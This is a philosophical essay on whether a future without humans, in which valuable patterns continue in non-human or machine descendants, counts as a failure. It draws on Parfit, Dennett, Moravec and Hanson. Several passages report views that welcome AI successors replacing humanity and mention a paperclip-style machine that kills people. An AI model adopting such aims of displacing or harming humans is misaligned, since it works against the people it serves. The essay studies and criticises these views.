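# If valuable patterns continue after humanity is gone, has the future failed?

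## The question and the argument in six premises

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, would make human extinction bad, and part of the disagreement is about what comes afterwards. Some people hold that humanity matters because of the patterns it carries, such as thought, love, inquiry and art. A pattern is an arrangement or way of working that different material can carry. For example, a tune can pass from a singer to a record, and a language from parents to children. Whatever carries a pattern at a given time is its bearer. The pattern-continuation view is that what matters about humanity's future is whether its valuable patterns go on, whoever or whatever bears them. The human-survival view is that humanity's own survival matters in a way that no successor, however good, can fully replace.

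The two views differ on cases like this one. A million years from now, no human exists. Something descended from us has affairs of its own, but we could not name the patterns in them or tell which grew out of ours. Someone who says this future is not a failure means that it meets the standard by which we should judge futures, and part of the dispute is what that standard is.

A person can accept the verdict without thinking that anyone should bring this future about. They can also still regret the loss of humanity, much as someone might mourn a dead language without calling the century in which it died a failure. The verdict also leaves open how humanity ended. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, a process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows it. A massacre would be a terrible way of going extinct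 whatever came next. So suppose that the last humans die peacefully after long lives, and that only the state of the world after them is in dispute.

### From *Mind Children* to the quarrel over successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea an influential early form in his book *Mind Children* (1988). The idea grew out of a theory about individuals. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one clump of neurons at a time. He argued that the patient survives, because a person is a pattern and a process, and the body is only the machinery that runs them. Moravec repeated the claim in *Mind Children*, in a passage that Shores (2009) quotes in *Do Posthumanists Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*. His interest was partly personal, as he was sure that machines would overtake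 us, found this annoying, and wanted to go with them.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec also foresaw a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny". Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, points out that he was cheerful about this and even suggested ways to help it along. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) expected these descendants to take up projects that we cannot now conceive of. Minds would trade and merge memories until "death" and "identity" no longer meant what they mean today. Moravec's early picture of the future therefore already included the unrecognisable future in the million-year case.

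Moravec offered two consolations. A surgeon might turn you into the machine, or the machine might be your child. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he relied on the second, calling the machines "ourselves in more potent form," and thought that humans should give them every advantage and then bow out. The million-year verdict needs only this second consolation, since nobody alive in that future has to be one of us.

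Philosophers took up the thought more carefully, and Finneron-Burns collects several of their statements in *‘Humanity’*. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2013 that the biological concept of a species does not match what we have reason to value, so humanity could turn into another species without catastrophe. Derek Shiller went much further in 2017, arguing that if artificial creatures would live significantly better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction and leave them the resources.

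Technologists had meanwhile begun to make the same argument more publicly, as the journalist Sigal Samuel recounts in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Effective accelerationism, a movement for developing advanced AI as fast as possible, began in 2022. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, hosted an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that currently carries it, which is close to the distinction between a pattern and its bearer. A researcher from a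 major AI company told Samuel that he could accept the end of humans because human text had gone into training the machines, so in some sense the human spirit would live on. Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to us.

It is hard to tell how many people think like the guests in that room. Samuel could quote only the keynote speakers by name, and people who accept an invitation to discuss worthy successors are a poor sample of technologists, let alone of people in general. But the subject has kept coming up. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reported on a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which the author David A. Price described a camp of "cheerful apocalyptics". Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, described a Silicon Valley host who congratulated his dinner guests on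 being the last generation that would need to think about biological procreation. In July, Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, warned that many people were getting used to a push to digitise the whole world, including humanity.

Most enthusiasts in this debate go further than claiming that a future without humans, a million years from now, need not be a failure. They want humanity to be replaced, and some want it soon. A person could think them reckless and still accept the claim about the distant future.

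### The argument

The numbered argument below is a reconstruction. It includes the claims needed to defend the verdict, but Moravec, Faggella and the others each assert only some of them.

1. What matters in a thing's survival is that its pattern goes on, whatever bears it.
2. Our patterns can go on in descendants that are not human.
3. The patterns that go on would be worth having.
4. Humanity has no further value whose loss would make the future a failure.
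5. A future with continuing valuable patterns meets the right standard of non-failure.
6. We may believe this of a future whose patterns we do not know.

If all six are true, we may believe that the million-year future is not a failure.

Premise 1 is about things in general. Moravec argued for something like it in the case of persons, but a defender of the verdict has to extend it to humanity, which is a much looser thing than a person's mind. Premise 3 also needs its own support, because premise 1 doesn't distinguish good patterns from bad ones. A feud, for example, has a pattern that can outlive everyone who started it.

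In premise 2, "descendant" means anything that inherits features from us through a causal chain, biological or not. The premise is only about what is possible. Someone who accepts it may still think that most ways of handing over the world would pass on very little of us, and that a pile of human text, for instance, would pass on our sentences but not whatever made people write them.

Premise 5 implies premise 4, at least for the futures in question. If every future in which valuable patterns continue meets the right standard, then no further loss, including the loss of humanity, could make such a future a failure. Premise 4 is still worth stating separately because believers in the human-survival view deny it, and a defender who assumed premise 5 without arguing for premise 4 would be assuming what they need to prove. Premise 4 does not imply premise 5, because someone could agree that humanity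 has no special value and still think a decent future has to achieve much more than keeping some good patterns going.

Premise 6 is about belief, while the other five are about what is possible and what is valuable. In the million-year case we do not know what the patterns are, so premises 1 to 5 could all be true without our being justified in feeling confident that this particular future passes.

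A quicker argument for the verdict makes no use of patterns. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes "equivalence views", on which extinction is bad only because going extinct involves suffering and cuts lives short. Anyone who holds such a view, as Torres does with qualifications, will find nothing bad in a peaceful end, even if it leaves the universe empty. On "further-loss views", being extinct is also bad, because it rules out such things as future happiness, art and science. The pattern-continuation view belongs with the further-loss views. Its adherents agree that an empty universe would be a loss, but they think descendants could prevent it.

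### Kinds of value

Premise 4 depends on what sort of value humanity has. A thing has instrumental value if it is valuable for what it brings about, as a vaccine is, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Finneron-Burns takes her definition of final value from the philosopher Johann Frick, who argues that humanity has it.

Many writers use "intrinsic value" to mean final value, the value a thing has for its own sake, and this is usually harmless. Strictly, though, a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself, while its final value can also depend on how it relates to other things. Finneron-Burns mentions the Great Sphinx of Giza, which may be valuable partly because it is the only one. A perfect copy would not change the original, but might still make it less precious. Humanity might likewise be valuable for its own sake because of its history or its place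 in the universe, in which case looking for a special feature inside human beings would not explain that value.

If humanity has only instrumental value, like Faggella's torch, then a better successor makes up for its loss. If humanity has final value, its disappearance is a loss that even good successors do not undo. Premise 4 might still be true in that case, since the loss may not be big enough, or of the right kind, to make the whole future a failure.

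### Ways for humanity to be gone

People who agree that we should avoid human extinction may disagree about almost everything else, because they use the words differently. Torres gives two examples. Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who argue for giving great weight to the far future, use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On definitions this broad, the million-year future might contain plenty of humans, so humanity would not be gone. Finneron-Burns defines humanity more narrowly, as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so that humanity ends if machines replace us, even machines that can do everything we do. Each definition comes close to settling whether the future has failed, so the six premises use "human" to mean a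 member of *Homo sapiens* and leave the value of anything else to argument.

Torres is a fierce critic of the people who welcome successors, but the distinctions in their 2023 essay are useful to either side. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out and never returns. Final extinction happens when the species dies out and, in addition, has no successors to take its place. There is also normative extinction: we do have successors, but they lack something that successors ought to have, such as consciousness. A fourth possibility, phyletic extinction, appears in Torres's comments under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, where it means that *Homo sapiens* turns into a new species. Nobody need die early for that to happen, and there may be no day on which the last human dies. (In those comments Torres uses "terminal" for the case without successors,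 which the 2023 essay calls "final". The 2023 usage is clearer, because it lets us say that the species is gone and leave open whether anything came after it.)

The million-year future involves either terminal or phyletic extinction, but not final extinction, because something descended from us still exists. Premise 3 concerns whether this future involves normative extinction.

### Four test futures

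It helps to consider a few futures in which we know what the descendants are like, each chosen to challenge a particular premise. In all these futures, the last humans die peacefully.

In the first, people alter their own biology a little in every generation. Parents always recognise their children, and no generation notices a break, but after a million years the heirs have nothing identifiable in common with us. This is phyletic extinction. It tests premise 1 because if a pattern can change completely and still continue through an unbroken chain of descent, it is unclear what would count as the pattern ending.

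Next, suppose that people build intelligent machines and bring them up on human culture, including its books, songs, arguments and family jokes. The human population then dwindles until nobody is left. This is terminal extinction without final extinction, and it tests premise 2 because the machines have inherited much from us, but not our bodies or genes. Much depends on whether the machines are conscious. Torres describes a world that looks exactly like ours, with people playing music and going to bars, in which nobody has any experience. Many of those who welcome machine heirs would call that world worthless. The case therefore has a conscious version and an unconscious one, and the unconscious one also poses a problem for premise 3.

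In the third future, humanity dies out and leaves nothing behind. Aliens who have never heard of us later settle on the empty Earth, and their lives are as good as our descendants' lives would have been. They are successors because they take our place, but nothing about them comes from us. (Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, but also writes of successors that we leave behind, so it is unclear whether this is final extinction.) This case tests premise 4. If the aliens' future lacks something that a future with our descendants would have had, then it matters where good lives come from, and a believer in human survival will ask why coming from us should matter if being human does not. If their future lacks nothing, premises 1 and 2 are unnecessary, because a future can succeed without anything of ours continuing in it.

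Finally, our descendants might make only things nobody could value. The stock example is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In the version Torres discusses, it kills us for our atoms, and the result is normative extinction. The version considered here leaves out the killing and assumes that the machines got their engineering and persistence from us, so some of our patterns do continue in them. This future tests premise 3. "Nobody could value" means that no possible judge, however patient or well informed, could value what the machines make, which is a much stronger condition than our finding it dull.

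Each of the four futures can be used to test premise 5 if we vary how well things go, though none is specifically a test of it. The altered heirs might live very well or only just well enough to be worth having around, and the right threshold for non-failure must lie somewhere in that range, possibly at one end. Premise 6 is harder to test this way because these futures are described and the million-year future is not. The person judging that future doesn't know what the descendants are doing, and they could be making paperclips.

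## What a pattern is, and when it continues

Premises 1 and 2 are about patterns continuing, so they need an account of patterns that lets us tell when one has stopped. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) offered a test that borrows from the mathematics of information. Suppose you want to send someone a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. You can always list the dots one by one, which takes 900 bits, and Dennett calls this list the bit map. But if the picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, you can say so in far fewer bits. On Dennett's definition, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody ever finds that description. Data with no shorter description are random.

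Under this definition, a pattern can include some errors. Dennett printed the striped picture six times, with different amounts of random noise. A picture with a little noise still has a short description, which gives the rule for the stripes and lists the dots that break it. More noise makes the list longer, and for the noisiest picture the rule and list together are no shorter than the bit map. That picture no longer contains the pattern, although the same program printed all six. So a thing can come from a pattern without containing it, and a defender of premise 2 has to show more than that our descendants came from us.

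Dennett also points out that calling a whole picture "F" does not shorten its description to one letter, because a code with a name for every possible 900-dot picture needs names up to 900 bits long. Likewise, calling whatever exists in a million years "civilisation" does not show that it has anything in common with ours.

Patterns in this sense are everywhere, and it is hard to describe a future in which none continue. You can describe a salt crystal by giving the arrangement of a few atoms and how it repeats. Erosion cuts branching valleys and wind sorts sand into ripples, and their regularities let us describe them in much less space than a list of every grain would take. All of this will go on in a future without life. A comment on Dennett in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* adds that even randomness compresses well if we want to reproduce only the statistical character of a signal,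 since anyone can model coin tossing by tossing a coin.

The pattern-continuation view is therefore about valuable patterns, and Dennett's test does not show which patterns are valuable. A crystal compresses much better than a love affair, but that does not make it more valuable. Anyone who holds the view needs a separate theory of value, and can use the theory of patterns only to explain how valuable things can last.

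The view also requires that the patterns be ours. Premise 2 is about whether a future contains particular patterns, while Dennett's test tells us only whether it contains some pattern. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) comes closer to what premise 2 requires. It proposes that we ask how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program can do the interpreting. With a long enough codebook, someone could read *Hamlet* into the ripples on a beach, but the play would be in the codebook. Similarly, if someone needed a thousand pages of contrived argument to find human friendship in the affairs of our remote descendants, the friendship would be in the argument.

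A second example of Dennett's is good evidence that a pattern can move from one bearer to another, though it is a pattern nobody has to care about. In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, each cell of a grid is on or off. At each tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns or stays off. Certain arrangements of five lit cells, known as gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. No cell moves, and a glider soon leaves its original cells behind, but Dennett treats it as the same glider throughout. Stray lit cells in its path can destroy it.

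### Persons and their copies

Moravec's robot surgeon example depended on the claim that a person is a pattern. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued for the same claim using facts about ordinary bodies. In Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), he argued that the particles in his body change within weeks and only their organisation lasts. He compared himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks. His timescale may be too short for some parts of the body, but his argument requires only that the material changes while the person remains.

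Kurzweil recognized that copies are a problem for this claim. In *How Can We Possibly Tell If It's Conscious?*, he expected that we would eventually be able to scan and copy the pattern. If the original is still there afterwards, it is hard to believe that the copy is the same person. In *Who am I + What am I*, he pointed out that gradual replacement ends with the same result, a new person and no old one, although it seems safer because the two never exist side by side. He concluded that gradual replacement would end him even if his pattern survived, and then wondered whether ordinary life, which also replaces his parts, was constantly doing the same to him.

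The most famous version of the problem is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine on Earth records the exact state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body, and radios the information to Mars, where another machine builds a replica out of new matter. Many people would regard this as a fast way to travel. A new scanner then leaves the body intact but damages the heart. The traveller on Earth, with a few days to live, talks by video link to a healthy replica who plans to love his wife, bring up his children and finish his book. If the traveller pinches himself, the replica feels nothing.

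If a person were just a pattern, these two men would be one man, because they have the same pattern. But one is about to die and the other has forty years ahead of him. Like two white billiard balls, they are what Parfit calls qualitatively identical (exactly alike) but not numerically identical (one and the same). A pattern can have many instances, as a novel can have many printed copies, and the loss of one is a real event even if others remain.

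The objection refutes the claim that a person is a pattern, but not premise 1. The million-year verdict depends on whether the continuing pattern preserves what matters, not on whether any descendant is one of us.

Even so, two cases show that premise 1 is too loose. Suppose that the scanner sends its signal and nobody on Mars switches on the other machine. The signal travels through space with every detail of the traveller intact, so by Dennett's test his pattern is in it. But no one is thinking his thoughts or missing his wife. A perfect recording of every human mind, buried on the Moon and never run, would be no better. It would preserve the organisation of thought and love without containing either. Art is less clear, since some people would say that an unread poem is still worth something. Moravec called a person a pattern and a process, and these cases show that the process is necessary.

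A recording that somebody runs later is different. Parfit describes a gold watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. Philosophers can disagree about whether the watch existed during that month, but the owner gets his watch back. Similarly, a civilisation that restarted from an archive could be the original one, whether or not it existed in the meantime.

Suppose that humanity dies out and leaves no trace, and that fifty million years later, by coincidence, a species elsewhere starts to speak English and writes *Hamlet* word for word. Our patterns would be active again, but it would be odd to say that they had continued, because nothing in the first culture caused anything in the second. Parfit describes a similar case, in which a climber falls and loses consciousness. The climber later seems to remember exactly what his companion shouted just before the fall, but only because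 the companion told him afterwards. His accurate belief is not a memory, because it does not depend on the experience in the right way.

Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) uses a requirement of causal continuity to help distinguish being the same person from being an exactly similar person. If we adopt the same requirement here, a pattern continues only if it is active later because it was active earlier. Someone could reject the requirement and hold that the coincidental *Hamlet* is as good as an inherited one. But then descendants are only one way of getting the right patterns, and the argument no longer needs premise 2.

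### What Parfit thought matters

Parfit thought that, for the dying traveller, having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, even though the replica is someone else. He based this view on his account of the relations that connect the different times in a person's life.

Parfit starts from direct psychological connections. Remembering an experience connects you to the person who had it, and carrying out an intention connects you to the person who formed it. Keeping a belief, desire or character trait is also a connection. Psychological connectedness consists of these direct connections, and it comes in degrees. Parfit calls connectedness strong if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

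If you are continuous with yourself ten years ago, and that earlier self is continuous with a child twenty years before, then you are continuous with the child. Strong connectedness does not carry over like this. You may be strongly connected each day to yourself the day before, all the way back to childhood, and still remember almost nothing of any particular day in your childhood. Parfit says that identity over time must carry over as continuity does, so it cannot consist in strong connectedness, although he thinks connectedness is the more important relation.

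Parfit uses an imagined surgery to argue that identity is not what matters. Suppose surgeons move half of your brain into Jack's body, and the person who wakes up has your memories, character and intentions. If only this transplant succeeds, you have good reason to think you have survived. Now suppose the surgeons also successfully move the other half into Bill's body. You cannot be both people, because they are two different people, and nothing makes you one rather than the other. But Parfit argues that your relation to the person in Jack's body is the same as before. If that relation contained what matters in the first case, it still does in the second, even though it can no longer be identity. He concludes that what matters is Relation R, which is psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, and he says any cause will do.

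The argument relies on the idea that what matters between you and a future person depends only on how the two of you are related, not on what happens to Bill. That is plausible for survival but less obvious for value in general, as the example of the Great Sphinx and its imagined copy suggests.

Some philosophers reject Parfit's conclusion even about persons. Thomas Nagel, as Parfit reports, thought that if someone destroyed his brain and produced a replica, the replica would not be him and its survival would not be as good as his own. Parfit admits that many people would agree. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, instead disputes the moral implications that Parfit drew from Relation R, which Parfit had introduced as an account of rational concern for one's own future. Premise 1 needs an even longer step, from what a person should care about in their own survival to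 what makes the future of a whole species go well.

### From one mind to a species

Parfit's comparisons make this step look smaller than it is. To persuade people that there is no deep fact about personal identity, he compared persons with nations, clubs and political parties. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) mentions the Norman Conquest, which weakened some of the continuities that make up a nation. We may be unsure whether the same nation survived, but once we know what happened to the people and the political system, there is nothing more to find out. In *Reasons and Persons*, he calls such questions empty because their different answers only describe the same events in different ways.

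Humanity is much more like a nation than like a soul, so this part of the account applies to it easily. If we knew everything about our descendants' bodies, minds and history but still wondered whether they were *really* humanity, we would probably be wondering about how to use a word. This somewhat helps the pattern-continuation view, since nobody can object that the descendants lack a hidden essence of humanity. But it does not refute the human-survival view, whose supporters can say that the value lies in ordinary facts, such as the presence of human beings living human lives.

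The rest of Parfit's account is harder to transfer, because his connections are mental and a species has no single mind in which to have them. Historians know a good deal about the Bronze Age, but humanity does not remember it. Nor does humanity intend anything in the way that Parfit's traveller intends to finish his book. Archives can substitute for memory, and long projects for intention, as when one generation lays the foundations of a cathedral and another puts on the roof. These substitutes can be causal connections, and they come in degrees, but no single subject has them. You can look forward to tomorrow's breakfast because you expect to eat it, and this seems to be a large part of why Relation R matters to you. No one looks forward to the year one million in that way. The reason to care about humanity's connections must therefore be that the things they preserve are valuable, and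 again we cannot learn from a theory of survival whether they are.

It is also unclear how much a species can change and still be the same species. Parfit points out that a Camberwell Beauty is an egg, a caterpillar, a chrysalis and a butterfly in turn, and remains one organism. But if an artist repaints a self-portrait until it is a portrait of his father, he has destroyed the self-portrait, although the two pictures are more alike than the caterpillar and the butterfly. An unbroken chain of changes is enough for an organism to continue, but not for a painting. Premise 1 covers things in general, even though different kinds of things continue under different conditions. In the first test future, people alter their own biology a little in every generation, and whether humanity continues depends on whether it is more like the butterfly or the painting. Parfit noted that nations are not organisms.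 A species is not an organism either, although it is made up of organisms.

In *Personal Identity*, Parfit describes creatures halfway between a person and a family line. They are like us, except that they reproduce by dividing. Each one is as close to the two that result as you are to yourself tomorrow. The new creatures can remember their predecessor's life and carry out its plans. But memories fade, plans succeed and give way to new ones, and character drifts. After enough divisions, the first creature has what Parfit calls a descendant self. It is continuous with that self but may have no direct connection to it. Parfit says it is as distant from that self as he is from his great-great-grandson.

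### How quickly likeness fades

A simple calculation shows how fast a culture can lose its original features. Suppose each generation keeps a random 99% of the previous generation's features and replaces the other 1% with new ones. After *n* generations, the expected share of original features is 0.99ⁿ. If a generation lasts 25 years, a million years is 40,000 generations, and the expected share is almost zero.

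| Generations | Years | Share left, nothing protected | Share left, 20% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 99% | 99.2% |
| 69 | 1,725 | just under 50% | 60% |
| 98 | 2,450 | 37% | just under 50% |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.004% | 20.003% |
| 40,000 | 1,000,000 | effectively 0% | 20% |

In the third column, each generation inherits almost all of the previous generation's features, but after 69 generations less than half of the original features remain. If we borrow Parfit's "at least half" as a rough threshold, the first and last generations are no longer strongly and directly connected, although continuity holds because every link in the chain is strong. A defender who says that our patterns continue because the chain is unbroken is using "continue" in a sense that allows all of them to disappear.

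The 99% figure is invented, and the result is very sensitive to it. If each generation kept 99.99% of the features, about 1.8% would survive a million years, and if each kept 99.999%, about 67% would. For half to survive, the rate would have to be roughly 99.998%. Real cultures also don't lose features at random. A custom that has lasted three thousand years may be more likely to survive than last year's slang, and some features depend on others, so losing one can lead to losing many more.

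The last column of the table allows for some of this by assuming that 20% of the features never disappear and the other 80% fade at the old rate, so the share left after n generations is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ. The halfway point moves only from 69 generations to 98, but in the long run the overlap levels off at 20% instead of falling toward zero. Over a million years, a small protected core preserves more than a large improvement in how well each generation copies the rest.

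Whether a fifth is enough depends on which features are protected. The future may have kept most of what we value if they are kindness and curiosity, but very little if they are the QWERTY keyboard and a preference for round numbers. The sum treats all features as equal, which no one who cares about valuable patterns should do.

A feature can also last because many other things depend on it. Nearly all life on Earth has used the same code to translate genes into proteins for billions of years, because most changes to the code would ruin almost every protein at once. So a feature can be both very specific and very durable. But the features that last for this reason aren't necessarily the ones we would choose to keep.

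Other features last because anyone who loses them runs into practical problems and has to relearn them. Builders who forget arithmetic, for example, will struggle to build sound roofs. We can therefore be fairly confident that our descendants will have arithmetic, but we would expect any other species that builds things to have it for the same reason.

People can also protect a feature on purpose. Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates and intends to give them to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which nobody can revoke without his wife's consent, and asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think he has ceased to exist. A civilisation might likewise decide that certain things are essential to it and set up institutions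 to guard them. But his wife has to keep her promise for only one lifetime. Over 40,000 generations the guardians would change along with everyone else, and each generation would have to want to guard the same thing.

Parfit's essay on later selves assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly give it less weight, and in extreme cases none. For example, he says, we may owe less to distant cousins than to close family, and nothing special to very distant cousins. On that assumption the fading matters morally, because the fact that a pattern was once ours would give us hardly any reason to care about descendants who share 0.004% of our features. Their lives might still be very good, but the reasons would have to be unrelated to their resemblance to us.

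### Fine and coarse descriptions

The sum started from a ready-made list of humanity's features. How long those features last depends on how the list describes them, and two accurate descriptions can give very different answers. If the list contains particular words, most of them will be gone in a few thousand years. A thousand years have been enough to make Old English unreadable to most speakers of modern English. If the list instead contains "having a language", that feature has lasted since well before writing began.

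Dennett's definition does not determine which pattern to use. He describes two people who bet on the next item in a series of data. Jones uses a simple rule and puts up with many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated rule and makes fewer errors. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with much less work. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on things like how dangerous errors are and how much effort we can put in.

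He also distinguishes three attitudes to noise. Sometimes we want an exact copy, as someone might with a sacred text. Sometimes we care that there is variation but not which variation, as with jazz. And sometimes we ignore the noise and keep only the main shape. Each attitude is a reasonable way to choose a description for a given purpose, but when we ask whether a future has failed, we disagree about the purpose. A person who loves the Welsh language and a person who loves human communication can agree on every fact about a future without Welsh and still disagree about whether the pattern that mattered has survived.

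The pattern-continuation view therefore has a problem whether we describe our patterns finely or coarsely. Finely described patterns are unmistakably ours, but they vanish within centuries or a few millennia. Coarser ones, such as inquiry, cooperation or care for the young, may well last a million years, but beings who have never had anything to do with us may have them too. If we count our descendants' inquiry as ours because they inherited it, we are relying almost entirely on the inheritance and very little on the likeness. Even the inheritance is doubtful for patterns this coarse, because intelligent descendants would probably have become curious about the stars whether or not we had been.

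The defender's best reply is to look for a pattern coarse enough to have a fair chance of lasting but distinctive enough to count as ours, and a combination of features could be both. A set of coarse features may be rare among intelligent species even if each feature is common. Suppose there are twenty such features, perhaps including music for dancing, jokes, grief for the dead and an interest in prime numbers. Each has a 95% chance of lasting a million years among our descendants and a 50% chance of turning up in an unrelated species. If the chances are independent, our descendants have about a 36% chance of keeping the full set, while the unrelated species has about a one in a million chance of having it.

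These probabilities are made up, and it is doubtful that the traits are independent, since a species that has language and lives in groups may develop jokes and grief together. Still, the example shows that premise 2 can be true in an interesting sense. Our descendants could inherit a recognisable combination of our ways of living without our bodies or our particular songs. Machines trained on human culture might have such a combination, although we could not tell from a description of their behaviour alone whether they were conscious.

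In the million-year case, we can't be sure of even this much. The combination might still be there in a form we know too little to recognize. Or it might have faded long ago, leaving beings who are linked to us by 40,000 generations of good parenting but share with us only what any intelligent species would.

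## Whether being our descendant is enough

Even if the beings of the year one million share nothing distinctive with us, they will exist because we did. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, thinks we should be loyal to our descendants however strange they become. He argued this in his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, whose title borrows Moravec's phrase. The essay is about machines, but most of its reasoning would apply to anything that comes from us.

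### The case for strange descendants

Hanson uses "gene" broadly, to mean whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. For billions of years those parts were mostly DNA. But people learn much of what they do from other people, and Hanson thinks most human genes, in this sense, have been in culture for at least ten thousand years.

We want AIs to live and work among us, so we are giving them many of these cultural genes. Hanson's examples include laughter, friendship, music, law and inquiry. When AIs help build better AIs, they will tend to pass these features on. So AIs will be our descendants, and Hanson means this literally. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argues that natural selection does not need DNA, only things that tend to cause later things like themselves, which have the same tendency. On his account, the later things are descendants of the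 earlier ones.

Hanson says evolved creatures are wary of rivals who exist alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. Because advanced AIs do not exist yet, he thinks people who fear them for being strange are treating descendants as rivals, which he calls "a huge evolutionary mistake". He compares these people to someone who wants to stop anybody from leaving Earth, because space is so big that the people living there would eventually dominate and might kill everyone who stayed behind. Hanson thinks this person has forgotten that the people in space would be Earth's descendants, and he sees AIs the same way, as descendants who would settle the space of possible minds.

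The distinction between rivals and descendants is less clear than this suggests, because children usually exist alongside their parents for a while and could become their rivals. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on whether AIs would inherit our aggression, describes natural selection as brutally competitive and says that most organisms will destroy their rivals if they can get away with it. But rivalry is mainly a worry about how humanity might end, and in the million-year case the last humans die peacefully.

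Hanson's best point is about consistency. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he argued that their worries about AI depend little on how artificial our descendants are. The people in the first test future, who alter their own biology a little in every generation, could end up as strange as any machine. Someone who welcomes them but not equally strange machines has to explain why the difference matters. But someone who sees nothing to value in the machines might instead decide that they were too relaxed about the altered humans.

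### Pebbles, viruses and novels

Hanson defines descendants broadly. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants, though he thinks they are poor ones because they share very few of your features and friction soon stops them. A computer virus that copies itself is also a descendant of its author, and is likely to have a longer line of descendants if it can vary its copies. A novel is a descendant of its author too, as are other novelists it influences.

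Hanson therefore thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more features from you, need your support most, do the least harm to your other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread widely in a broad range of scenarios. He thinks advanced AIs would do well by these standards, since they are already inheriting almost everything they can from our culture.

This ranking is sensible, but it means descent alone is not enough even for Hanson. The pebbles are descendants, and nobody has to indulge them. A machine that killed people would also rank low, because its victims would be descendants of earlier people too.

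The criteria are also hard to apply to the million-year future. By then nobody alive today can support anyone, and the heirs may have inherited almost nothing recognisable from us. Hanson could reply that each generation only has to indulge the next, and that the heirs are the result of 40,000 generations doing so. But a series of reasonable choices can have a bad result, as when a family sells one field in every generation, always for a good reason, and ends up without a farm.

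### Which influences to keep

Even if you accept that natural selection favours people who indulge their descendants, you may not see why you should care. Hanson answers this in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, which starts from how hard it is to judge strange futures. Most people take their values from the culture around them and mix in their own temperament and experience. These values are detailed enough for the choices they usually face. But Hanson thinks that if people were given a choice picked at random from all possible choices, most would hardly know what they wanted and would react to superficial features.

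We can try to extend our values to strange cases by looking for simpler patterns behind them. Suppose a woman notices that one photograph of a hungry child moves her more than a report about a thousand hungry children. She may decide that this is an error, and that she really values children being fed. She would then be keeping one of the influences that shaped her and rejecting another as noise.

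Hanson asks which influences we should keep. At one extreme, you could endorse every accident that affected you, down to the wording of a question that changed a decision. At the other, you could see yourself mainly as a product of genetic and cultural selection whose core aim is to keep succeeding under that selection. Your kindness and your love of music would then be guesses about how to succeed, and you would give them up if they stopped working.

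Most people are somewhere in between. They would keep their kindness even if it turned out to be a losing strategy, but would happily lose an irrational fear of moths. Hanson cannot find a satisfactory principle for where to draw the line. He finds it hard to accept every accidental trait, so he is "tempted" to see his core as trying to win the selection game. He admits this might feel awkward, but asks what other principled options there are.

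If Hanson is right, the million-year future already has what matters most, because the line of descent has lasted. It would not matter that connectedness had faded to nothing, as long as continuity remained.

### A score of 4.9

Hanson has put numbers on some of these judgements. His book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy run by ems, computer emulations of particular human brains. Ems think so fast that they live through millennia in one calendar year, and Hanson expects their whole age to last only a year or two. Bryan Caplan, also an economist, asked him on Econlib (2016) to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): Earth as it is, the age of em, and the age of em if it ends in human extinction within a year.

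Hanson objected that he was presenting himself as an expert on facts, not values. But he did answer, treating 0 and 10 as the worst and best cases for the entire future.

| Future | Hanson's score |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without AI until they naturally die out | 2 |
| Civilisation reaches the age of em | 5 |
| Civilisation reaches the age of em, and biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

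Hanson gives reaching the age of em 3 points, thirty times the 0.1 he subtracts if biological humans die out. He also prefers a future with ems and almost no time left for humans to one in which humans live out their natural span without AI.

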